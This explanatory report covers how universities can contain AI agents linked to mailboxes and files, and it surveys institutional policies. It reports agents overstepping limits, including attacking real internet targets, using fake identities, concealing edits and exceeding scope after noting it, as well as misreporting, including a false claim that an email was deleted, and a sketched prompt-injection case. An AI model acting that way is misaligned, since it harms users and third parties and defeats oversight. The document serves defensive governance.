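# Containing AI agents connected to university systems: permissions, audit logs and suspension

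## How an AI agent gains access to university systems

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as sending mail or running commands. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, an agent keeps working after the first instruction and can change things in other systems. Universities have started to give such software access to staff and student accounts. Syracuse University's *Using Claude’s Microsoft 365 Connector* explains how to link Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to a university mailbox, calendar, files and Teams messages. Harvard's *AI Connectors* and Stanford's *Available Connectors for AI Services* list Gmail and Outlook among the services that approved AI tools may access.

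An assigned task is what a person asks an agent to do, together with the limits they set on how the agent may do it. For example, a professor who has to account to a funder for a travel grant might ask an agent to search her mailbox for receipts from the past year and enter the dates and amounts in a file.

### The loop

A language model takes in and produces text, so it needs a surrounding program to open a mailbox. The program gives the model the professor's request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as searching the mail for "receipt" between two dates. A tool carries out the search with an access token, a time-limited digital credential that lets software act in a system without the user's password. The program returns the messages to the model as text, and the model proposes the next step, such as opening one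 of them or searching again for "invoice". This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or something stops it.

An AI agent may fetch tools and data for the model many times within one task, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026) describes the steps for a Microsoft mailbox. The prompt causes a tool to send a request to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Outlook, Teams and stored files. The model then processes the returned data before the user sees it.

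One sentence from the professor may therefore turn into dozens of tool calls that nobody listed in advance. An ordinary script runs the commands its author wrote, whereas an agent generates its commands as it works. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, calls this behaviour non-deterministic, meaning that the same request can lead to different steps each time. But every tool call also passes through software separate from the model. That software can refuse the call, record it or hold it until a person approves it, and a university can apply many of its controls at that point.

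### Connectors that act for a signed-in person

A connector is a link that lets an AI service read from or act in another system. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which a system offers an agent a defined set of data and actions. South notes that the original design had no authentication and that the protocol's developers added it after outside feedback.

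Most connectors to a personal mailbox use delegated access, which means the agent acts on behalf of a signed-in person and can reach at most what that person can reach. Microsoft gives the example of a permission named Files.Read.All. If the permission is delegated, an application can read only the files its user can open, but if it is granted to the application itself, the application can read every file in the organisation without a user signed in. Both types have the same name, so an administrator has to check which type is being requested before approving it.

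Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 uses delegated permissions. To find the receipts, the agent can search the professor's whole primary mailbox and any shared mailbox she has the right to read, such as a department's. If the university has switched on the connector's write tools, the agent can then create the file of dates and amounts in her storage. It cannot forward a message with a receipt attached, because the connector's sending tools reject attachments.

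An audit log records who or what took an action, what the action was, what it affected, when it happened and the result. When Claude acts through the connector, the log lists the professor as the user, because the connector makes its calls "as the signed-in user", according to Anthropic's set-up guide. The fields Anthropic lists for Microsoft's log are time, user, operation and resource. Emails that Claude sends carry a header that marks them as agent-initiated, but Teams messages and changes to files and calendars carry no such mark. Anthropic keeps its own record of tool calls, which an investigator could compare with Microsoft's log, but they would have to suspect an agent first. South describes the same gap across the industry and proposes a token that identifies both the person who gave the authority and the agent that used it.

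A connector's abilities can also change after it has been approved. In April 2026, Claude could not create documents, emails or messages through this connector, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. It can now do all three. This change supports the rule in the University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the risks of agents, which requires a new security review whenever a vendor's product changes.

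### An account of the agent's own

An agent can instead have an agent identity, which is an account or identifier of its own that separates its actions from any person's. In Microsoft's Agent 365, such an account can have its own mailbox, file storage and place in the organisational chart. The account has no password, and the software authenticates with credentials tied to the agent's registration.

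The new mailbox starts with no receipts in it. If the professor forwards them, the agent sees only the receipts and nothing else of hers, but she has then done by hand most of the job she wanted to delegate. She will be tempted to give the account access to her whole mailbox instead. An administrator could also give the agent an organisation-wide permission to open every file, which would be worse. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* rules this out where a user would normally sign in to manage their own resources, and tells developers to use delegated access there.

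An agent with its own account appears in the audit log under its own name. The experimental agent in Microsoft's *Entrabot Identity Research*, which has its own account and mailbox, "writes audit events against its own object ID", the number that identifies its account in the directory. A separate name helps anyone reconstructing an incident, but it does not by itself show that the account belongs to a machine. According to Microsoft's FAQ on agent identities, anything an agent does from a user account is logged as a user's action, and an investigator has to look up the object ID to find out what kind of account it was. Microsoft's guide to the logs describes a field, agentType, that marks agents, but software retrieving the records must send a special request header to see its value for agents' user accounts. A university that wants to tell agents from people in its logs therefore has to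 set up its queries to send that header beforehand.

### Control of a browser or terminal

An agent can also work without a connector or an account, either in a browser where a person has already logged in or in a terminal, a window for typing commands. The *Agentic AI Guidelines* from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, define a computer use agent as one that interacts with systems much as a human user would, by clicking, scrolling and filling in forms.

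Such an agent can reach whatever the session can. Most universities use single sign-on, where one login opens many systems, so the professor's webmail may share a session with the finance system, the grade book and her payslips. In a terminal, the agent runs commands with her permissions on her files and on any research computer to which she has an open connection. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* says such agents need "almost full access" to a person's browser, computers and cloud files. This access is useful because, if the hotel never emailed a receipt, the agent can fetch it from the hotel's website.

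The professor's name appears in the log, quite possibly with her own laptop and network address beside it. Wharton judges that destination systems, the university systems that an agent reads from or acts in, cannot reliably detect such access. South adds that the agent bypasses the controls that organisations have built for software-to-software requests, because its activity looks like a person using a web page. The browsers themselves may also be insecure. A University of Washington team studied seven with built-in agents and found that four gave attackers ways around the same-origin policy, the rule that keeps one open website from reading another.

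### People with several roles, data of several kinds

An agent with delegated access can be as broadly authorized as the person it acts for, and people at a university are often hard to classify. A doctoral student who teaches is both a student and an employee. She reads her own grades and enters other people's, and an agent acting for her can inherit both roles even if she had only one in mind. A visiting researcher has a temporary account, a contract with another employer and perhaps an AI subscription that the host university never reviewed. Many people also work on laptops they own. The University of Missouri System warns that IT departments may block agents on university machines, but that does not stop an agent on a private laptop with the same webmail open.

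Permissions for single users are not enough for shared research storage, where members of a laboratory have different rights and projects come under different contracts. South points out that no popular protocol supports an agent that serves a group, because the login standards assume one user for each authorisation. If a laboratory's agent runs with the professor's access and posts its answers in a common channel, a visiting researcher can read material there that only the professor is allowed to open.

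The data within one university are just as mixed. The University of Arkansas' *Data Classification Questionnaire* covers patients' medical histories, student transcripts, payroll bank account numbers and export-controlled research data. Universities use data classification to rank data by the harm that exposure would cause. The University of Delaware's *University Information Classifications* defines three levels of risk: low, moderate and high. Published information is low risk. Student records, personnel information and unpublished research data are moderate risk, and staff may share them only with people who need to know. The boundaries differ between universities. The University of Colorado puts part of its student data in its highly confidential group, along with health records, staff direct-deposit numbers and export-controlled research.

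Data classification fits poorly with software permissions because it sorts data by content, while a connector's permission covers a type of object. Mail.Read, the permission behind Claude's email search, covers the user's mail, whether a message holds a taxi receipt or a student's medical note. Under Utah State University's *Institutional Data Classification*, an item that falls into two categories takes the higher one. By the same reasoning, a professor's whole mailbox would rank near the top of the scale, although the receipts job needs only a few dozen low-sensitivity messages. Booth and colleagues leave a further problem open, which is how to set the sensitivity of an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources and how to tell whether the user may see it.

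The usual response is least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the access its task needs, and only while the task needs it. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance*, updated in August 2026, tells staff to give an agent only the files, data and applications the task requires and to remove the access afterwards. For the receipts, that would mean access only to messages from certain senders within the grant period, ending when the report is submitted. Anthropic's list of permissions has no options that specific. Even if it did, someone would have to know in advance which messages matter, and finding that out is the job the professor has delegated. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable", but do not claim to have the answer.

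### Leaving the assigned task

Even when nobody is attacking it, an agent can misread a request and act on the mistake with tools it is allowed to use. For example, the professor writes "clean up the receipts", meaning the list, and the agent moves the original messages to Deleted Items, which the Microsoft 365 connector allows. The University of Kansas' *AI Agents* explains that a chatbot only gives a wrong answer, while an agent carries out its mistake by deleting files, changing grades or sending the wrong message, often before a person can intervene. The University of Birmingham recalls two stories of agents departing from their users' requests, one about Claude deleting a company's database and one about an agent deleting the emails of Meta AI's alignment director.

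Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in an email, file or web page and that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It is possible because the loop passes both the professor's request and the contents of her messages to the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which text is an instruction to follow. Suppose a stranger who has the professor's email address but not her password sends her a message with the subject "Invoice". A line in white letters on a white background tells AI assistants to find her password-reset emails and forward them to an outside address. She sees only an invoice, but the agent's search passes the whole message to the model, including the hidden line, and the agent's next tool call may forward the emails. Delegated access gives little protection here, because the professor herself is allowed to read and forward those emails. The University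 of Vermont warns that web pages, PDFs and remote services can also carry hidden instructions.

An agent may also pursue the right goal by unauthorised means. For example, if one receipt is missing, the agent might find the professor's airline password in an old message, log in and download the receipt. The list is then complete, but the agent has used a credential that nobody gave it for that purpose. In a minor real-world version described in Wharton's guidelines, some agents will solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep automated visitors out, although a well-behaved agent should not. Users can easily miss this kind of departure because they have little reason to ask how the agent finished a report once they have it.

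A misunderstanding, an injected command and a forbidden shortcut can look alike in an audit log. Each may appear as "Message forwarded", and an investigator can tell which occurred only by seeing the task and what the agent had read just before. Booth and colleagues therefore list tracking prompts and data sources as a separate aim from logging actions.

### Permissions, audit logs, disclosure and suspension

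Universities have four controls against these departures. Permissions limit the damage in advance. An agent that can read mail but cannot send anything cannot forward the password emails, even if it reads hidden text instructing it to. Permissions are much weaker against misuse of access that the task requires.

Audit logs let people review what an agent has done. The University of Vermont wants users to check, before they start an agent, that someone will be able to review its activity. A log is less useful if the agent can alter it, and an agent in a terminal may have write access to the files that record its commands. Booth and colleagues ask how to make such records tamper-proof.

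Incident disclosure means telling affected people, institutions or authorities that an agent did something unauthorised. It depends heavily on the log. If the log shows only that the professor forwarded emails, the university may never learn that an incident occurred. In the airline case, the affected company is outside the university and sees an ordinary customer login.

Suspension stops an agent's work and access until someone has reviewed what it did. It is broader than revocation, which cancels a single access token or permission before it expires. The University of Kansas tells users to stop an agent immediately if it visits unexpected sites, handles sensitive data or begins changes they did not intend. Users can do this only if they are watching the agent, and some agents keep running in the background, according to the same advisory.

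Whether a university can suspend an agent without also locking out its user depends on how the agent gained access. If a professor's agent uses a connector, the university can cut off the connector and she keeps her mailbox. If the agent has its own account, the university can disable that account without touching hers. According to Microsoft's Agent 365 documentation, the agent's user account disappears when an administrator deletes the agent, but according to Microsoft's answers on agent identities, the account stays in the directory, unable to sign in, until someone removes it manually. If the agent works in the professor's browser, it uses her session, so the IT department has to log her out to shut it out of the university's systems. If the agent is still running on her laptop, it can resume when she logs back in.

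## What agents did in tests when given email, files and internet access

The earlier examples from the professor's mailbox were invented, but in 2026 researchers gave agents working accounts and recorded real departures from instructions. A group led from Northeastern University in Boston invited colleagues to try to make six agents with email and a command line fail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set agents difficult security exercises and found that some had acted against strangers on the internet. The rates depend heavily on the test. One OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, went outside its permitted targets in 0% of cases in one test and completed an attack on forbidden targets in 29% of runs in another.

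### Six agents and twenty testers

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents for two weeks and asked twenty AI researchers to probe them. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer with 20 gigabytes of storage, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service where its owner and the testers could message it. Each agent could run commands on its computer without restriction and edit the files containing its own operating instructions.

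Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which something went wrong and five attempts that failed, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email. Two of the eleven cases could easily happen in a university office.

### A request to delete an email

People often ask university offices to delete messages they regret sending, such as a medical note sent to the wrong address. In one test of a similar request, a researcher gave an agent called Ash a fictional password in confidence and later asked it to delete the email. She was not Ash's owner, the person with authority over the agent and its accounts.

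Ash had no tool for deleting a message. It looked for alternatives and eventually offered to reset its whole email set-up, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher agreed, and confirmed when Ash asked her to. Ash then wiped its mail configuration and reported that the secret was gone. When the owner opened the mailbox on the email provider's website, the message was still there. Ash had only cut off its own access, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

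Ash asked for confirmation before taking drastic action, as many university rules require. But it asked the person who wanted the deletion, and she had no right to approve the loss of someone else's mail. A confirmation step protects an office only if the agent asks the person responsible for the account.

The false report could do more lasting harm than the lost configuration. An office would notice within the hour that its mail had stopped, but it might tell the sender of the medical note that the note no longer existed, and neither would have a reason to check. Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector would limit damage to the configuration because it gives an agent no command line with which to wipe a mail program. But an agent could still report a message as deleted when the connector had only moved it to Deleted Items, where it still exists.

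### A stranger who asks for the mail

In the second case, an agent called Jarvis managed the mailbox of a fictional man, Danny. The team planted messages there containing his Social Security number, bank account number and medical details, none of them marked as secret. A researcher with no authority over the mailbox then asked Jarvis for information. Jarvis refused his direct request for the Social Security number, but by the end of the test it had given him the unredacted number, along with the bank and medical details.

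In a related test, Ash gave a researcher who was not its owner the senders and subject lines of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. It then gave him the full text of nine messages that other people had written. In a student services mailbox, the subject lines alone could reveal who had appealed against a failed year or asked for medical leave.

A vendor might show a result like Jarvis's first refusal in a demonstration, or an IT department might record one in a short trial. The refusal showed only how the agent handled one wording of one request. Jarvis still had access to the number, which led to the disclosure.

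These two cases are most relevant to agents that strangers can write to. Ash and Jarvis took requests from anyone who messaged them on their Discord server or by email. A connector that serves one signed-in professor takes its requests from her, so a stranger would have to reach it through prompt injection. An agent that answers an office's public enquiries address is open to strangers in the same way Ash and Jarvis were.

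### Agents that kept going

Several other cases involved tasks with no set end. When a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages, they kept the exchange going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. When a researcher asked Ash to keep watch on one file, it started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the set-up was complete. On a shared research computer, programs like these could keep running long after people had forgotten the request and use up a laboratory's allocation.

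In another exchange, a researcher pressed Ash to leave the chat server. Ash agreed and then announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it answered whenever someone new wrote to it because it had no way to block messages or halt itself. Suspension therefore has to cut off an agent's access from outside rather than rely on the agent's promise to stop. People can also misjudge when suspension is needed. One owner shut down Flux because they believed two agents were caught in an endless loop, but it later emerged that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

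Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that particular failures exist, not to estimate how often agents fail. One example of each failure was enough, and they did not count the attempts behind each success. Their testers were trying to cause trouble. The software was at an early stage, its scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the team had placed no restrictions on the agents' tools. The two-week test shows what a hostile or merely persistent correspondent can get from a loosely configured agent. It does not measure how often an agent would fail at ordinary tasks, such as sorting a professor's receipts.

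### Real targets during a security exercise

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which seven models worked on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. The agents had permission to attack the simulated network and find a protected piece of data, and nobody tried to mislead them. AISI gave them live internet access to download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure the models' full ability.

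In 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. The agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI adds that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and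 that this depended on people being careful.

According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but the agents received no explicit rules on how to use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same with correct instructions. A week before the incident came to light, AISI had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

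Office tasks can also be impossible and leave the method unspecified. If a professor asks for every receipt and one no longer exists, an agent with a browser has a reason to keep trying other ways to get it. She could make this less likely by telling the agent that an incomplete list is acceptable and that it should report what is missing. None of AISI's runs tested how well such an instruction works.

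The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July 2026, but AISI learned of it only on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general network monitoring, since AISI had no live monitoring of the exercise itself. It has since begun to add some and to tighten controls on internet access. A university with a good procedure for disabling accounts would face the same delay in detecting a problem if nobody were reading the logs.

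The ten affected runs behind the 8.2% figure were not independent events, because some later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left online. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained line of activity. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts, or when the agents were treating the exercise as fictional.

By contrast, a much larger review by Anthropic found few serious incidents. After its models had entered outside systems during security evaluations, Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. This is some evidence that such break-ins are rare, although Anthropic relied on its own model to look for them. It is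 much weaker evidence about minor overreach, such as an agent reading a folder it should not have, because the search was for cases as serious as an intrusion.

### The same kind of attack in simulation

AISI next tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, this time without a connection to the real internet. The model worked in an isolated environment and first received a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. AISI again switched off the classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI ran a smaller set of tests on GPT-5.5, so that result is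 weaker evidence.

AISI then tightened the instructions to limit the agent to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still completed the attack in a few runs. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some runs the agent noted in its written reasoning that an action was out of scope, then went ahead on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Clear instructions are worth writing, but a university that relies on them alone has no way to stop an agent that disregards them.

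GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Something similar could happen by accident at a university. An agent might email a professor to ask whether it may log in to an airline's website, and take her out-of-office message, which tells correspondents to proceed as they think best, as approval. Software that holds a tool call until a named person approves it would prevent this, because an automatic email could not release the call.

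AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results. A model that detects signs of a simulation may behave better or worse than it would on a live system. Agents can be good at finding such signs. In April 2026, AISI reported that an OpenClaw agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite initial countermeasures.

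OpenAI's own test ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. The company based the test on lessons from an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permitted targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%, according to the company's launch announcement. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

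Both rankings may be correct for their own tests. They may differ because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to avoid the kind of failure its test measures and the improvement did not carry over to AISI's scenario, but neither organisation has established this. A developer's claim of 0% covers the situations in its own test and may not extend to a university's shared mailbox.

### The model OpenAI held back

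On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model sometimes continued without asking for permission, used external tools when that was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Neither article gives a rate for any of these failures.

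The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. This matters to anyone choosing an agent for office work, because the persistence that helps an agent finish a tedious reconciliation can also lead it to look for a way past a locked folder. Vendors therefore need to report figures for what an agent did during its tasks as well as how many it completed.

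The decision shows that a developer sometimes catches such problems before release, but released models may still have them. AISI's 29.2% figure is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released with safeguards. AISI had switched those safeguards off for the test.

In newer AISI results from December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both took control of the research section of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models were assigned this attack, so the results don't show how often agents leave their tasks. But an agent that does so on a university network could do more harm than before, because it may now have the skill to get far into the network.

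The conditions of that test also favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Unlike a university's network, the test network had no cloud login services or real users. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

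### What rate a university can infer

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in three of these tests, and its rate ranges from 3% to 48%.

| Model | AISI, July 2026: runs with any unsanctioned action on the live internet | AISI, September 2026: simulated runs with a completed out-of-scope attack | OpenAI's test: cases in which the model exceeded its permitted targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) | – | – |
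| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) | 6.3% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 29.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% (smaller set) | – |

The columns measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. AISI's September figure, for example, excludes runs in which the model began an attack but did not finish it.

None of these tests took place in a university's live administrative systems, and their conditions differ from office work. Disabled safeguards and very hard tasks probably raise the rates, and hostile testers also raise the number of failures. But it is fairly easy to recognise when an agent exceeds the written scope of a security exercise, whereas an agent that opens a colleague's file in a shared folder may leave no sign that anyone would question. The figures therefore cannot serve as an upper or a lower limit for an agent with access to a mailbox.

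A university can still conclude that some current models depart from their instructions under some conditions, even without an attacker, and that neither a written limit nor a request for permission reliably prevents this. These findings are enough to justify restricting access in advance, but a finance office cannot use them to estimate how many incidents to expect per thousand invoices.

To estimate that number, the university would have to run its own trial, and a short trial without incidents would be weak evidence that departures are rare. If an agent departs from its task with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no departures in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 100 tasks without a departure, the university could therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. It would need about 300 such tasks to rule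 out rates above 1%. At a rate of 1%, a university whose staff delegate 10,000 tasks a term would have about 100 departures.

The calculation assumes that later tasks resemble those in the trial and that the model stays the same, so the count must restart whenever the vendor updates the model. It also assumes that someone finds every departure. Ash's owner found the undeleted email by opening the mailbox on the provider's website. A trial that relied on the agent's own summary would have recorded that task as a success.

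## Ban, approve or advise: Colorado State, Mid Sweden, Georgia and Stanford

Even without a reliable failure rate for agents, a university has to decide whether staff and students may connect them. Colorado State University and Mid Sweden University have told people to keep certain agents off their systems. The University of Georgia reviews requests to connect AI services, with different reviewers for different systems. Stanford and the University of Vermont leave most of the decision to the user and publish advice. A professor who wants an agent to collect her travel receipts would get different answers at these universities, and some would be much more likely than others to find out if she ignored the answer.

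### Bans on OpenClaw

Several universities have issued notices against OpenClaw, the open-source program that Shapira and colleagues used for their six agents. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* lists the main dangers, including unpatched vulnerabilities, weak access controls and malicious third-party add-ons. It also describes such agents' productivity benefits.

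Colorado State University's *Cybersecurity*, a page of security alerts, advises students, faculty and staff not to use OpenClaw on university devices or accounts. Claw Times, a news site, calls the same notice a ban. It reports that the university told people not to use OpenClaw to "access, process, or store university-related information" because the program can change files, send emails and run commands while nobody is at the computer. Whether the notice is advice or a ban matters if someone ignores it, because a university can more easily discipline a person for breaking a rule than for declining advice.

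The university advises anyone who has connected OpenClaw to immediately revoke its permissions to services including Microsoft 365, OneDrive and the teaching platform Canvas, according to Claw Times. It also recommends uninstalling the program and checking sent mail, cloud storage activity and calendar entries for unexpected actions. Deleting the program from a laptop does not by itself cancel a permission that Microsoft has on record. The user is well placed to check the sent folder because the agent's messages go out under her name and she knows which ones she wrote.

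That check finds only actions that leave a visible trace. If OpenClaw had read a student's medical note and posted it to a website, the sent folder would look normal. Canvas is not one of the places to check, even though it is among the permissions to revoke and an agent with an instructor's access might have changed a grade there.

The OpenClaw notice also covers only one product. The Collegian's *CSU faculty members discuss role of AI policy across departments* (2026) reports that Colorado State has no campuswide AI policy and leaves classroom use to departments and instructors. Colorado State's *Generative AI Tools at CSU* fills more of that gap than the notice does, with a rule that allows outside tools such as ChatGPT and Claude only for non-sensitive, public information. A mailbox is not public information, so using any outside agent for the receipts job would break this rule.

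Since 7 May 2026, the University of Helsinki (2026) has prohibited OpenClaw "and similar personal autonomous agent platforms", such as IronClaw, ZeroClaw and Nanobot, on its centrally managed devices. It worded the ban broadly because, it explains, an open-source project may change its name and reappear in new versions.

The bans also differ in what they cover. SMU's *OIT Quarterly Security Update* (2026), from Southern Methodist University in Texas, does not approve OpenClaw for devices the university owns or manages. CUHK's *Beware of agentic AI security risks*, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, tells users not to install it on machines connected to the campus network and not to let such tools process any personal data. Suppose the professor runs OpenClaw at home on her own laptop. The device rules at Helsinki and SMU do not apply to her, and at CUHK only the rule on personal data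 does. Colorado State's notice does apply, because it covers university accounts as well as devices. A rule about accounts fits the risk better, since the mailbox is just as exposed wherever the program runs, but it is harder to enforce on a computer the university cannot inspect.

### Mid Sweden's ban on AI browsers

In February 2026, Mid Sweden University's *Agentic AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, and Dia are not permitted* (2026) announced a ban on browsers that can act for their users. The three it names are made by OpenAI, Perplexity and The Browser Company. The university reasons that such a browser gains the same access as its user, so one manipulated web page could affect both the user and the university's systems. It also objects that data may go to cloud services outside the European Economic Area without sufficient control. It considers these risks incompatible with its duties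 under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

The ban covers work computers, tablets and phones. It also covers private devices used for work through the university's network, cloud services or remote connections, so it applies to a professor's home laptop once she opens her university webmail. The university will contact anyone who uses one of these browsers despite the ban. They must uninstall it immediately and may not use it again without explicit approval.

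Mid Sweden still allows AI services that it has formally approved, provided the user chooses what to enter and the service has no direct access to the browser, files or internal systems. The professor may therefore paste her receipts into an approved chatbot, but she has to find them first, so she loses much of the time she hoped to save. In return, the service receives only the text she selected, and a hidden instruction in a stranger's invoice cannot make it forward her mail, because it has no tool to do so.

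The announcement refers to browsers "such as" these three, but its practical instructions name no others. The University of Washington team had already found seven browsers with built-in agents to study. A staff member who installs a different one might think it is allowed, unless she also reads that only approved AI tools may be used for work.

Mid Sweden explains what happens after it finds a banned browser but not how it finds one. On a managed computer, an IT department can check the list of installed software. On a private laptop, where the browser's activity looks like the professor's own, the university would probably learn of it only if she mentioned it or something went wrong.

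### Georgia's approval by type of system

The University of Georgia's *Integration Request Guidelines for AI Tools* cover four services that its central IT office supports: ChatGPT Edu, Claude Enterprise for Education, Gemini AI Pro for Education and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Who reviews a request depends on which system the service would connect to. In the table below, a data steward is a person responsible for one kind of university data. A Red Team is a group of security staff who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

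| System the AI service would connect to | Georgia's examples | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| An account outside the university, with no university data | Personal Gmail | No reviewer named |
| The university's Office 365 or Google services | – | The security office's Red Team, after testing |
| Enterprise systems and systems directly linked to them | Banner, OneSource, GACRC; Smartsheet | Leadership and governance committees, and data stewards |
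| Other systems with student data, under a data protection contract | Top Hat, Kaltura | Data stewards, after a check of the contract |
| Other systems without sensitive or restricted data | GitLab, Calendly | The system's owner |

The professor's mailbox is in the second row, so the Red Team, whose job is to try to break systems, would examine the connection before she used it. The guidelines do not list the Red Team's tests. A useful one would be to send emails with hidden instructions to a trial mailbox. Even a thorough test would only cover the connector as it was that week, and the guidelines set no date for a second test. A rule like the University of Minnesota's, which requires a new review after each change to a product, would close this gap.

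Georgia includes systems "with direct connections" to enterprise systems, which covers cases where an agent reaches sensitive data through an intermediate system. For example, an agent connected to a project spreadsheet in Smartsheet may find records there that came from a more closely guarded system. By the same reasoning, the last row of the table looks lenient, because Georgia lets the system's owner decide whether AI can connect to a Calendly account linked to university mail. Illinois State University refuses Calendly itself, with or without AI, because the scheduling app requires "risky levels of access" to shared Microsoft 365 resources, according to its *Microsoft 365 3rd party app consent requests*.

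Georgia's guidelines also do not cover commercial subscriptions from the same four vendors, other vendors' services, custom-built models or the installation of agents on university systems. They therefore offer no guidance to a professor who pays for her own Claude subscription or one who wants to install OpenClaw.

### Default blocks in Microsoft 365

An approval rule is much stronger if software enforces it. A university can require an administrator's consent before an application gets access to a user's Microsoft 365 account. Illinois Tech automatically blocks every application that requests such access and publishes a list of those that have gone through its approval process. A block like this works even if the professor doesn't know the rule, because without consent her agent receives no access token and the connector can't open the mailbox.

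The University of Connecticut is stricter. It stopped supporting app integrations after auditors examined its Microsoft 365 set-up, and according to UConn's *Microsoft 365 App Permissions*, it must decline any request without a vendor contract that meets its security policy. The university's stated reason is that it has limited support for monitoring the security of these integrations. Refusing connections is a sensible default for a university that cannot monitor them, but the block also stops people from reading their Outlook mail in another email program.

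Illinois State's refusal to let ChatGPT connect to OneDrive shows why an individual's consent may not be enough. The connection would give ChatGPT access to everything in the user's storage, including documents shared by other people. A professor can accept the risk to her own files, but the colleagues who shared theirs with her never agreed to let an AI service read them.

Approval can be harder for students to get than for staff. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (UTC) completes a risk review before integrating anything with Microsoft 365, and its *Microsoft 365* (2026) explains that students cannot request a review directly. A professor must request the application and list the students who need it. UTC also warns that a "low-risk" rating does not mean no risk, because permissions, vendor practices and software behaviour can change.

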